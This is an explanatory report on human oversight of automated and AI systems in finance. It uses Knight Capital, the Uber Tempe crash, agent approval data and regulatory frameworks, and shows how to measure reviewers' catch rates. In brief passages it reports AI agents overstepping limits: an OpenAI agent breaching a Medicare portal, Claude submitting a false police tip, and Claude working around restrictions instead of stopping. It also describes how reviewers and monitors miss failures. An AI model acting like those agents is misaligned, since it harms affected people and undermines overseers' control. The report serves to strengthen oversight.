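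Five months earlier, Knight's chief executive had signed the annual certificate required by the SEC's market access rule, supported by certificates from eight senior employees. The SEC found the certificate defective because it referred only to "processes" for complying with the rule, but a correctly worded certificate would not have led anyone to read the emails. Knight later paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

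Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system and added a check for test data, but did not examine whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. If the lender repairs its payout software after a double payment, it should therefore also check whether the software that collects repayments could charge customers twice.

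### The Uber crash and the lone operator

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. Knight's staff had ignored a signal they received, but Uber relied on this one person to notice danger without any alert.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never predicted her path correctly. It recognised an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to rely on the operator in that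 situation instead of braking hard, partly to avoid false alarms.

An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, which the board judged probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But this operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, and looked up about one second before impact. Records showed that her phone was streaming a television show. The board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

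The NTSB also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash, because the company assessed risks poorly, oversaw its operators ineffectively and lacked adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a system that rarely fails. About five months earlier, Uber had replaced its two-person teams with single operators, who also had to record unusual events on a tablet. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The few checks they made caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine, but continued to rely on single operators staying attentive.

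Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo, the manufacturer, later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it may overstate the system's performance. Still, it suggests that an automatic limit could have acted in less time than a distracted person would need to react.

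In March 2019 a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and asked the police to investigate the operator further, as Fortune (2019) reported. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program while the show played on another phone, and argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car. The outcome fits the idea of the moral crumple zone, although she had a clear duty and could have carried it out if she had been attentive.

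When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and left the emergency braking on. If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a camera now sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber cut the maximum time in that seat from ten hours to four, with a compulsory break after two.

Shorter shifts would probably not have prevented this crash, though they are sensible. The operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes that evening, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue. It concluded from earlier research that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Even if the lender rotated its supervisors every two hours, there might still be nobody looking at the screen. The lender would do better to give the supervisor other work at the same desk, use an alarm to call her when she is needed, and notify a second person if she does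 not respond within a minute.

Both cases predate current AI. Knight's software followed fixed rules, and Uber's was an experimental driving system from 2018, so neither indicates how often a modern system will fail. The lessons about people and procedures carry over better, because an unread email or a limit that nobody has connected to the controls is useless whatever software is running. Failures may now be harder to detect. Knight could have compared incoming and outgoing orders, but no such count will reveal that an AI system is sending customers fluent but incorrect advice. A firm using such a system needs to check samples of its output as well as monitor the totals.

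### Stop mechanisms and drills

The lender's supervisor can pause payouts without asking anyone, but others may know of a fault before she does. If three customers call the arrears adviser to say they have received their loan twice, he should be able to pause the software himself. A needless pause of 15 minutes would delay about 22 payments. After the crash, Uber allowed any employee to request a suspension of testing for safety reasons, but someone must still be available to grant such a request.

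People will stop the system more readily if they can restart it quickly after a false alarm. If the committee chair and deputy are both unreachable on a Saturday, a 15-minute pause becomes a two-day one, and the adviser will hesitate to stop the system next time. The lender needs a rota for approving restarts as well as for watching the screen.

The stop also has to cancel actions already in progress. Under the FCA's trading rules, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, and to identify which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. That lets it stop one faulty algorithm without shutting down the rest. At the lender, a button that stopped new payouts but left 40 duplicates in the queue would not prevent those duplicates from being paid. An AI agent can be harder to stop because it may have started actions in other firms' systems.

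ESMA says a trading firm should be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the provider's consent or help. The lender's contract with its supplier should allow the same.

The safe state depends on the task. The payout software can hold its payments, since most customers can wait a few hours. But if the card system refused every transaction, 40 people a second would be unable to pay for food or petrol. The bank might instead switch to simple rules that approve small purchases and refuse large ones, and accept some fraud until the main system returns.

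Even holding payments requires staff. If a payments officer needs two minutes to check and release a loan by hand, 700 loans would take more than 23 hours. One officer could release about 180 in a six-hour day, so the lender has to decide in advance which customers to pay first, such as those whose rent is due. After the repair, the software should start with a small batch under a tighter limit. Before the restart, someone must also remove the loans the officer has already paid, or the software will pay them twice, repeating the error that led to the stop.

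A drill can show whether the supervision works. The FCA's trading rules require firms to test their continuity arrangements every year, including shutdown, and to test periodically whether staff with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours. The lender could send duplicate £1 payments to its own accounts late on a Friday afternoon without telling the supervisor. An observer would record when the alert appeared, when the supervisor noticed it, when she pressed the button and when the last payment left.

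Suppose the supervisor presses the button after four minutes, but payments continue for another six because the lender's bank has already accepted a batch. The lender had allowed almost seven minutes for the whole sequence, which took ten, so it has failed its own test even though she did well. More training for her would not help, so the lender would have to send smaller batches, arrange a way to recall them, or let the automatic limit act sooner.

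The drill should continue through the fallback and the restart, because a supervisor who has only practised pressing the stop button has not learned what to do with the waiting customers. The lender should also repeat the drill after changing the software. ESMA regards it as good practice for trading firms to consider retesting when they change an algorithm's alert triggers or the logic of its stop function, since even a small change to either could leave the stop button not working.

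## Overseeing AI agents

The lender's payout software repeats one kind of action, so a supervisor can follow a single total and a limit can stop duplicates. An AI agent is harder to follow because it chooses a different series of actions for each task. Suppose the lender buys an agent to handle requests from existing borrowers, such as moving a repayment date or refunding an overpayment. The agent handles 200 requests a day and averages 15 actions on each, such as opening a record, changing an entry or sending a message, for a total of 3,000 actions a day.

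### Many small steps

Mistakes accumulate over a long task. If the agent gets each action right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has about an 86% chance (0.99^15) of getting all 15 actions right. About 28 of the 200 requests would then contain at least one mistake.

If the lender had employees approve every action, at 30 seconds each, the approvals would take 25 hours of work a day. Clerks who needed eight minutes per request could handle all 200 by hand in under 27 hours, so the agent would save almost no staff time.

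Someone who approves actions one at a time can also miss harm that comes from the whole sequence. Suppose a nurse asks on 28 May to move her repayment from the 1st of the month to the 15th. The agent cancels the collection due on 1 June and books one for 15 June. On 2 June it finds no payment for the 1st, marks that payment as missed, sends her a reminder and adds a £12 late fee. At the end of the month it reports the missed payment to a credit agency. Each action looks reasonable given the one before, but together they leave the nurse with a fee and a worse credit record, even though she did nothing wrong.

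Someone approving an agent's actions often has only information that the agent selected or wrote. An employee approving the late fee might see only the agent's summary, "Payment due 1 June not received, standard fee applies." The summary is true, but it leaves out that the agent cancelled the collection. Opening the account might not help, because the agent also wrote the entry marking the payment as missed. A loan officer, by contrast, can compare an AI's income figure with a payslip from the borrower's employer.

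### How often people approve, and what they catch

The best data on approvals come from software development. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask users by default to approve its actions one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the actions were probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless.

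Anthropic tested what people do when asked to approve a dangerous action. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

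The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review requests badly. The fall from 17% to 5% fits research on rare errors, although testers who reviewed more requests may have been less careful from the start.

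An employee at the lender who approved one action every 30 seconds would reach her fiftieth in 25 minutes. If she then caught 5% of wrong actions, the lender would pay for 25 hours of approvals a day to find one or two of the agent's 30 daily mistakes.

People may also turn off approval requests. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. The lender should not let its approvers do this, but if they want to, it is probably asking them to approve too much.

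Users were much more critical when Claude Code presented a plan for a whole task, and rejected 39% of plans. They may often have rejected a plan because they preferred another approach, so the figure doesn't measure how often they caught mistakes. But a plan shows how the steps fit together, which can make an omission easier to notice. For example, the full plan might be "cancel the 1 June collection, collect on 15 June, treat June as paid on time if that succeeds". If the agent had to submit its whole plan, a clerk could notice if the last part was missing.

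Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

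Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving actions to monitoring them and stepping in when necessary. In terms of the five user roles, they move from approver towards observer. Anthropic acknowledges other possible explanations, including that experienced users take on harder tasks. Interruptions are also a poor measure of errors caught. In 32% of cases people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

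Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but the lender has no such test for a letter to a borrower in financial difficulty, so its staff may be slower to notice a problem.

### What Singapore and the FCA expect

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for firms that use AI agents. According to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), firms should limit an agent's powers before deploying it and define when a person must approve its actions. They should also apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and inform and train its users.

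IMDA warns that agents complicate the usual ways of assigning responsibility, which assume a fixed workflow. It wants firms to define the duties of everyone involved, including outside suppliers, and to revise them as the technology changes. It still wants a human to approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives deleting data, sending communications and making payments as examples.

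IMDA also wants firms to audit human oversight regularly to guard against automation bias. In its May update to the framework, it suggested monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). If a payments officer approved 60 refunds in four minutes, her manager would have good reason to think she had not read them. The update also covers what happens when agents take over entry-level work and staff forget how to do it themselves.

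Lee Wan Sie, who leads IMDA's work on AI governance and safety, says agents differ from earlier generative AI because they "can take action". The Asian Banker's *How much authority should banks give AI agents* concludes that firms have to decide how much authority to give a system, as well as evaluate its output.

CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026) reported in July that AI agents used in Singapore's financial sector, in areas such as wealth management, could soon face more safety checks before they carry out a task. The government is also reviewing its wider frameworks to account for more autonomous agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

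In Britain, the FCA set out its expectations for AI agents on 24 November 2026. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether they built the system or bought it. The firm must show that it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. The FCA is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O’Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA believes agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

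The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents. If a borrower's agent asked the lender for a refund, the lender would have to establish whether it was dealing with an agent, what the borrower had consented to and what the agent was allowed to do. It would also have to consider whether to accept payment instructions from an agent, and who would be liable if a payment went wrong. Otherwise, the two sides' agents could settle a refund that no person had reviewed.

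IMDA gives firms more detail about controls, while the FCA focuses on who is accountable for the results and what those people must understand. A lender that followed both would still have to work out how many actions one person can properly approve in a day.

### An owner, an identity and limits

The lender should name one manager as the agent's system owner. The head of customer service is a sensible choice, because her department answers the borrowers' complaints. Agents are easy to create and forget, so the lender should also switch off any agent whose owner leaves and isn't replaced.

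The agent needs its own account on the lender's systems. If it used a clerk's login, the activity log would show the clerk cancelling the nurse's collection, and the lender could not cut off the agent without locking out the clerk. The lender also has to know which firm's agent is contacting it. In November a member of Singapore's parliament raised the question of national digital identity infrastructure, and a minister described work on safeguards and standards for agents, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

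The agent's account should give it only the access it needs for its task, a principle known as least privilege. Inside Privacy's *Singapore issues governance and security guidance for agentic AI* lists this among IMDA's suggested controls, along with developing agents in an environment separate from live systems. For the lender's agent, reasonable permissions might look like this:

| Action | What the agent may do | Reason |
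|---|---|---|
| Read an account | Only for the borrower who made the request | It cannot disclose records it cannot open |
| Move a repayment date by up to 30 days | Act alone | Staff can move the date back |
| Refund up to £50 | Act alone, up to £1,000 a day in total | Each loss is small, but many could add up |
| Refund more than £50 | Wait for a payments officer's approval | The lender may not recover the money |
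| Add a late fee or report a missed payment | Wait for an arrears adviser's approval | A false report could cost the borrower other credit |
| Delete records or change its own permissions | Never | No borrower's request requires it |

The lender's account and payment software should enforce these limits. A written instruction not to refund more than £50 is weaker, because it works only if the agent interprets and follows it correctly. The limit on the daily total is also necessary, since 100 refunds of £40 would each be within the £50 limit but cost £4,000 together.

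Suppose 4% of the agent's actions need approval. At three minutes each, approving those 120 actions a day takes six hours, which is one employee's working day. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions taken by agents using its models through its programming interface were irreversible. The share needing the lender's approval is higher because reversible actions can also do lasting harm. The lender could correct the nurse's credit record in July, but by then she might have lost a mortgage offer.

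An approval screen should show more than the agent's request and summary. To decide on the late fee, the arrears adviser needs the nurse's original message and an account history that shows who made each change. He would then see that the agent had moved her repayment date four days before the payment it now called missed.

Staff should also read a random sample of the agent's other work, choosing whole requests instead of single actions. They should follow each account for a month, because the nurse's request looked complete on 28 May. Reading 20 requests a day at ten minutes each takes three hours and 20 minutes. If a fault affected ten of the 200 requests each day, one day's sample would have about a 66% chance of including at least one of them, and three days' samples about a 96% chance, though the reader would still have to recognise the fault.

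Approvals and sampling together take a little over nine hours a day, about a third of the time needed to handle the requests by hand.

A time limit helps with tasks that go wrong in ways nobody has listed. If the agent is still working on a change of address after 20 minutes, the software should stop it and pass the request to a clerk. The agent should also ask for help when it is unsure. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But the company cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments, so the lender should not rely on the agent's questions alone.

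The shift supervisor must also be able to stop the agent in the middle of a task. If she stopped it after it cancelled the nurse's June collection but before it booked another, the lender would never collect the payment. She therefore needs a list of unfinished requests and a clerk who can complete or undo them. The lender should practise this work in its stop drills.

### When output outgrows the reviewers

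A firm can start with a sensible amount of review but end up with too little as its agents produce more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect.

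The company reached its target, but only in the tenth month. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%. Reviewers wrote comments on 21%, down from 39%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 11 had no human review. By the end there were 310, and about 99 had none. Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, about 65, up from 39, so they were not doing less work.

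The company did not see an obvious drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they did not have to fix AI-written changes unusually often in the following two weeks. This is evidence against the assumption that less human review always means more harm. But He and colleagues note that their measures miss some defects and problems that emerge slowly, such as code becoming harder to maintain. The study also covers only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI.

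Data from other organisations are broadly consistent with this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use. For developers operating fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%. Agents can explain only part of this gap, because colleagues reviewed only about 50% of those developers' pull requests in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

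He and colleagues recommend that firms plan review capacity as carefully as output, decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and monitor what people no longer review. If the lender's agent went from 200 requests a day to 600, the daily approvals would rise from 120 to 360 and take 18 hours. The owner would have to hire two more people, shorten the list of actions that need approval, or refuse the extra volume. Otherwise, the payments officer would probably decide on her own to read less.

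### Two incidents that took months to report

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

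In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The tip probably did little harm because it was marked as spam. But this also meant that nobody in Philadelphia was likely to complain about it, so Anthropic could not rely on the police to discover its mistake.

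Anthropic disclosed the case in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions on real websites. It called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The actions occurred during Anthropic's own testing and internal use, so a firm's test agents need an owner, limits and monitoring as much as the agents that serve its customers. If the lender tested its agent with copies of real accounts and a working email connection, the agent could send a real borrower a threatening letter during the test.

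A delay like the one in Australia can arise because a firm takes months to notice what its agent did, or because it notices quickly but takes months to tell anyone. Better monitoring would shorten only the first delay, so the lender needs a separate deadline for each. Legal deadlines may not be enough. UK and EU data protection law, for example, requires firms to report many personal data breaches to the regulator within 72 hours, but that period begins only when the firm becomes aware of the breach.

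The lender could have its software list every time the agent messages or connects to an organisation outside an approved set, and have the shift supervisor check the list each day. If she found that the agent had written to a borrower's employer, she would tell the system owner and the head of compliance at once. The head of compliance, who already decides what to report to the regulator, should also be responsible for telling the employer and the borrower within a day or two, even if the lender has not yet found the cause. Otherwise, the developers may reasonably want to finish investigating first, and the people affected will not hear about it until then.

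### Whether a person has to stay in the loop

Some practitioners doubt that human approval can remain the main safeguard. At three Bank of England roundtables in late 2025, participants from banks and insurers said that agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted firms to focus more on testing, monitoring and setting limits on outcomes.

The Bank of England's AI Consortium, whose members come from financial firms, technology companies and universities, discussed the same problem. Its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (February 2026) record members' view that keeping a human in the loop could become "increasingly strained" as firms adopted agents and moved from back-office to market-facing uses. One member expected some errors to be so hard to detect that firms might have to monitor the parts of a system in real time, and not only its outputs.

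In June 2026, members of the Bank of England's Artificial Intelligence Consortium said that a human in the loop may not be practical in all contexts (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026). They suggested more use of wargaming, in which a firm simulates bad outcomes and unexpected inputs to see how its systems respond. They also discussed "execution boundaries", which separate a language model's reasoning from the fixed software that carries out its actions, much as the lender's payment software enforces the refund limit. The minutes record members' opinions, not the Bank's policy.

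*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than having a human in the loop. Anthropic, which sells agents, argues against rules that require a person to approve every action.

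If the lender took this advice, it would move employees from approvals to testing. Before launch and after every update, they would give the agent hundreds of invented requests, including one to change a repayment date just before a payment is collected. This would have a good chance of revealing the nurse's problem before it affected anyone. An executive would be accountable for the results, and staff would have a prepared response to each kind of failure. The main weakness is that testers can miss failures they did not think of, and holding an executive accountable afterwards would not reverse a payment.

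Microsoft puts more weight on the power to stop a system. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) describes the draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that Microsoft published that month for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. In most of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it will work.

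A lender that followed Microsoft's approach would run the agent only while someone with the authority and access to stop it was on duty, so it would have to pay for a night shift or switch the agent off in the evening. It would accept unfinished requests as normal and choose a supplier whose agent stops when it reaches a limit.

Stopping a system can cause harm too. At the consortium's February meeting, some members worried that a kill switch could disrupt critical functions, for example by holding up payments across the financial system. This is a good reason to let the supervisor stop one agent, or only its refunds, without shutting down everything else. Having no stop at all would not remove the risk, since a faulty agent could disrupt the same payments.

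The disagreement is mostly about approvals, because a person can have the authority to stop an agent without approving each of its actions. The data on coding agents support the critics of routine approval. But neither a stop button nor an accountable executive would have prevented the false tip in Philadelphia, which was a single message, complete as soon as the model sent it. For actions like that, a firm has to block the agent in advance, require approval, or accept occasional mistakes. If the lender found that its payments officer caught only 5% of wrong refunds, it should lower the amount the agent can request, because her approval would give borrowers and the lender very little protection.

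## Measuring whether oversight works

A firm can't tell from its ordinary records that a payments officer catches only 5% of wrong refunds, because those records show only which refunds she approved, not which were wrong. The firm needs a definition of effective oversight, and tests that compare people's decisions with answers it has established separately.

### What "effective" means

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They therefore consider an overseer effective if she has the power, knowledge, self-control and intentions to reduce it.

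A stop button that doesn't work gives an overseer only a "pseudo-option", not real power. She doesn't need perfect knowledge, but she must be able to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. She lacks enough self-control if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. A racist overseer of a university's admissions system could meet these three conditions but fail the fourth, good intentions, by overturning high rankings for applicants of colour.

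Sterz and colleagues summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions, because someone with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the result. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not say how much is enough.

The framework by Gaube and colleagues came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. It defines effective oversight as oversight that reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It separates a task, such as deciding loan applications, from the work of overseeing it. Overseers monitor the task, assess the risk, decide what to do, intervene, and monitor the effect. Besides real-time and systemic oversight, the framework has a compliance layer, in which staff enforce laws and contracts.

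The framework also helps a firm work out where oversight failed. To monitor a system, the overseer needs to have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. If an officer misses a £700 bonus in a bus driver's income, the payslip may not have been on her screen, she may not have read that line, or she may have thought he received the bonus every month. To intervene, she needs to be able to act, and a suitable action needs to exist. When the researchers applied their template to a hiring system, they found that it could become unclear how responsibility was divided between two designated overseers.

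The lender should measure results and use the four conditions to explain them. If its officers caught only 10% of errors, it would look for the cause by checking the reject button, the documents on screen, the officers' workload and their bonuses. If it checked only the conditions, a manager could mark all four as satisfied even if nobody had ever caught an error.

The committee should decide what results are acceptable before it sees any. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that without concrete standards, a firm can justify almost any oversight arrangement in hindsight as the best possible.

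### Why common indicators mislead

Suppose the lender's officers review all 1,000 daily files and override 5% of the AI's recommendations. Since 50 recommendations are wrong, the officers may have found every one. But officers who picked 50 files at random would have the same override rate. On average, they would correct two or three errors and overturn 47 or 48 correct recommendations. That would leave 95 wrong decisions, almost twice as many as the AI makes alone.

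The agreement rate has the same weakness, because it is 100% minus the override rate. Both are more useful at the extremes, though a high override rate is harder to interpret than a rate of zero. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a system known to make errors is not reviewing it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that frequent corrections do not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

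Review time can also reveal an inadequate review, but it can't confirm that a review was careful. If an officer approves a file after 20 seconds when a proper review takes ten minutes, she can't have read it. If the file was open for ten minutes, she may have read it carefully or been doing something else.

Even when people are really checking an AI's work, their activity can be poor evidence that oversight works. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent while the researchers tracked their eye movements, heart activity, clicks and typing. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed the available checks, and sometimes contained a defect that those checks did not reveal. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling very confident.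 They ran generic checks, failed to produce evidence that would have exposed the defect, or misread the evidence they had.

Asking officers whether they check carefully won't show whether oversight works either, because they may not notice when their checking lapses. Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, some of whom had noticed a lapse only after something went wrong. One began checking properly again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

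Training records show that an officer attended a course. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that practising on a system's errors can help people recognise them later, but a completion certificate doesn't show whether the course consisted of 50 practice files or an hour of slides. The lender could better judge whether the course worked by giving officers test files before and after it.

### From the catch rate to wrong decisions

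To know what review achieves, the lender needs both the catch rate and the false override rate. Suppose its officers catch 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly change 2% of its correct recommendations. They correct 30 of the 50 errors and miss 20. They also wrongly change 19 of the 950 correct recommendations, so 39 decisions are wrong after review.

| Who reviews the 1,000 files | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations spoiled | Wrong decisions left |
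|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Perfect officers | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Officers who catch 60% and wrongly change 2% | 49 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| Officers who override at random | 50 | 2.5 | 47.5 | 95 |

With a catch rate of 60%, the number of wrong decisions falls by only 22%, because the false override rate, though small, applies to 19 times as many files as the catch rate does.

In general, if p is the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the catch rate and f the false override rate, the share of wrong decisions after review is:

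p·(1 − h) + (1 − p)·f

Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if p is greater than f/(h + f), which for these officers is about 3.2%. Suppose a new version of the AI is wrong on 1% of files, and the officers' rates stay the same. They would correct six of the day's ten errors but change about 20 correct recommendations to wrong ones, leaving about 24 wrong decisions instead of ten. The lender therefore has to repeat the calculation after every major update.

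The count treats all wrong decisions as equally harmful. If an uncorrected error costs £400 and a wrong override costs £100, as in the lender's rule for choosing which files to review, review cuts the daily loss from £20,000 to £9,900, excluding the cost of the officers' time. The lender should report both the number of wrong decisions and the loss, because review removes only about a fifth of the wrong decisions but about half the loss.

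### Separating skill from caution

An officer can raise her catch rate by becoming better at recognising errors or by overriding the AI more often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates the two. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) explains the method with memory tests, but the same calculation works for loan files.

Each file gives the officer some evidence that the recommendation is wrong. The evidence tends to be stronger when there is an error, but a correct recommendation can look more suspicious than a wrong one. She overrides when the evidence passes a threshold that she sets, perhaps without realising it. Her results depend on that threshold and on how well she can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones.

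The usual measure of her ability to tell them apart is called d′ ("d-prime"), and the measure of her leaning is c:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −[z(h) + z(f)] / 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For a catch rate of 60% it is 0.25, and for a false override rate of 2% it is −2.05. The officers' d′ is therefore about 2.3. An officer who overrode at random would have a d′ of zero. Their c is about 0.9, and a positive c means that they lean towards accepting the AI's recommendation.

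With the same d′ of 2.3, officers with different leanings would produce very different results:

| Leaning towards acceptance (c) | Errors corrected | Correct recommendations spoiled | Wrong decisions left | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 44 | 118 | 124 | £14,200 |
| Moderate (0.68) | 34 | 32 | 48 | £9,600 |
| Present officers (0.9) | 30 | 19 | 39 | £9,900 |
| Strong (1.2) | 24 | 9 | 35 | £11,300 |

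Officers who lean neither towards accepting nor towards rejecting recommendations catch the largest share of wrong ones, but they leave the most wrong decisions because they also overturn more correct recommendations. Some leaning towards acceptance is sensible when 95% of recommendations are right. The best amount depends on how much harm each error does. The officers who leave the fewest wrong decisions cost the lender more than its present officers do, because they miss more of the expensive errors.

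Problems with d′ and c also need different remedies. If d′ is low, officers may need more time, better documents or more knowledge of the subject. If d′ is high but c is too high, they can recognise errors but are reluctant to act, so the lender should look at its bonuses and at what happens to people who override. A warning to "be more sceptical" might move officers from the third row of the table to the first, raising their catch rate from 60% to 88%. A manager who measured only the catch rate would see this as a success.

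The lender has to test officers on correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, because an officer who rejected every recommendation would catch every error. Wixted describes a common mistake of this kind in memory tests. If someone studies 25 faces and later says that all 25 look familiar, she may have an excellent memory, or she may say yes to every face. The tester can find out which only by also showing her new faces.

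The formulas don't work for rates of exactly 0% or 100%, so if an officer catches all 20 test errors, a standard correction counts this as 19.5 out of 20. The simple version of d′ also assumes that the evidence varies equally for correct and wrong recommendations, which may not be true of loan files. The lender should therefore publish the two rates beside d′ and c, so readers can see what the officers did without relying on that assumption.

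Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. To apply it to unfair outputs, a firm must first choose a standard of fairness, because otherwise nobody can say which outputs an overseer should have caught.

### Seeded test cases

The quickest way to estimate the catch rate is to place cases with known errors, called seeded test cases, in an overseer's normal work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes two American precedents. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray screens and measures how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must process test samples, whose results the tester knows but the laboratory does not, alongside samples from real patients,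 or face sanctions.

Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, want AI companies to test whether the people who review their AI agents catch deliberately planted failures. Apollo has already tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI this way. But the researchers found no published test of the human reviewers behind those monitors, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

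The lender could take an old application, change the personal details and attach a wrong recommendation, for example one that counts a bonus as regular pay. The file would look like any other in an officer's queue. The software would record her decision and then remove the file, so nobody would receive a loan or a refusal letter.

If the lender added ten such files a day, it would have 200 after 20 working days. If the officers caught 120 of them, their measured catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 67%, which is the range of true rates consistent with the result. With only 20 test files and 12 caught, the range would be roughly 40% to 80%, too wide for the lender to tell good review from mediocre review. To halve the width of the interval, the lender needs four times as many files.

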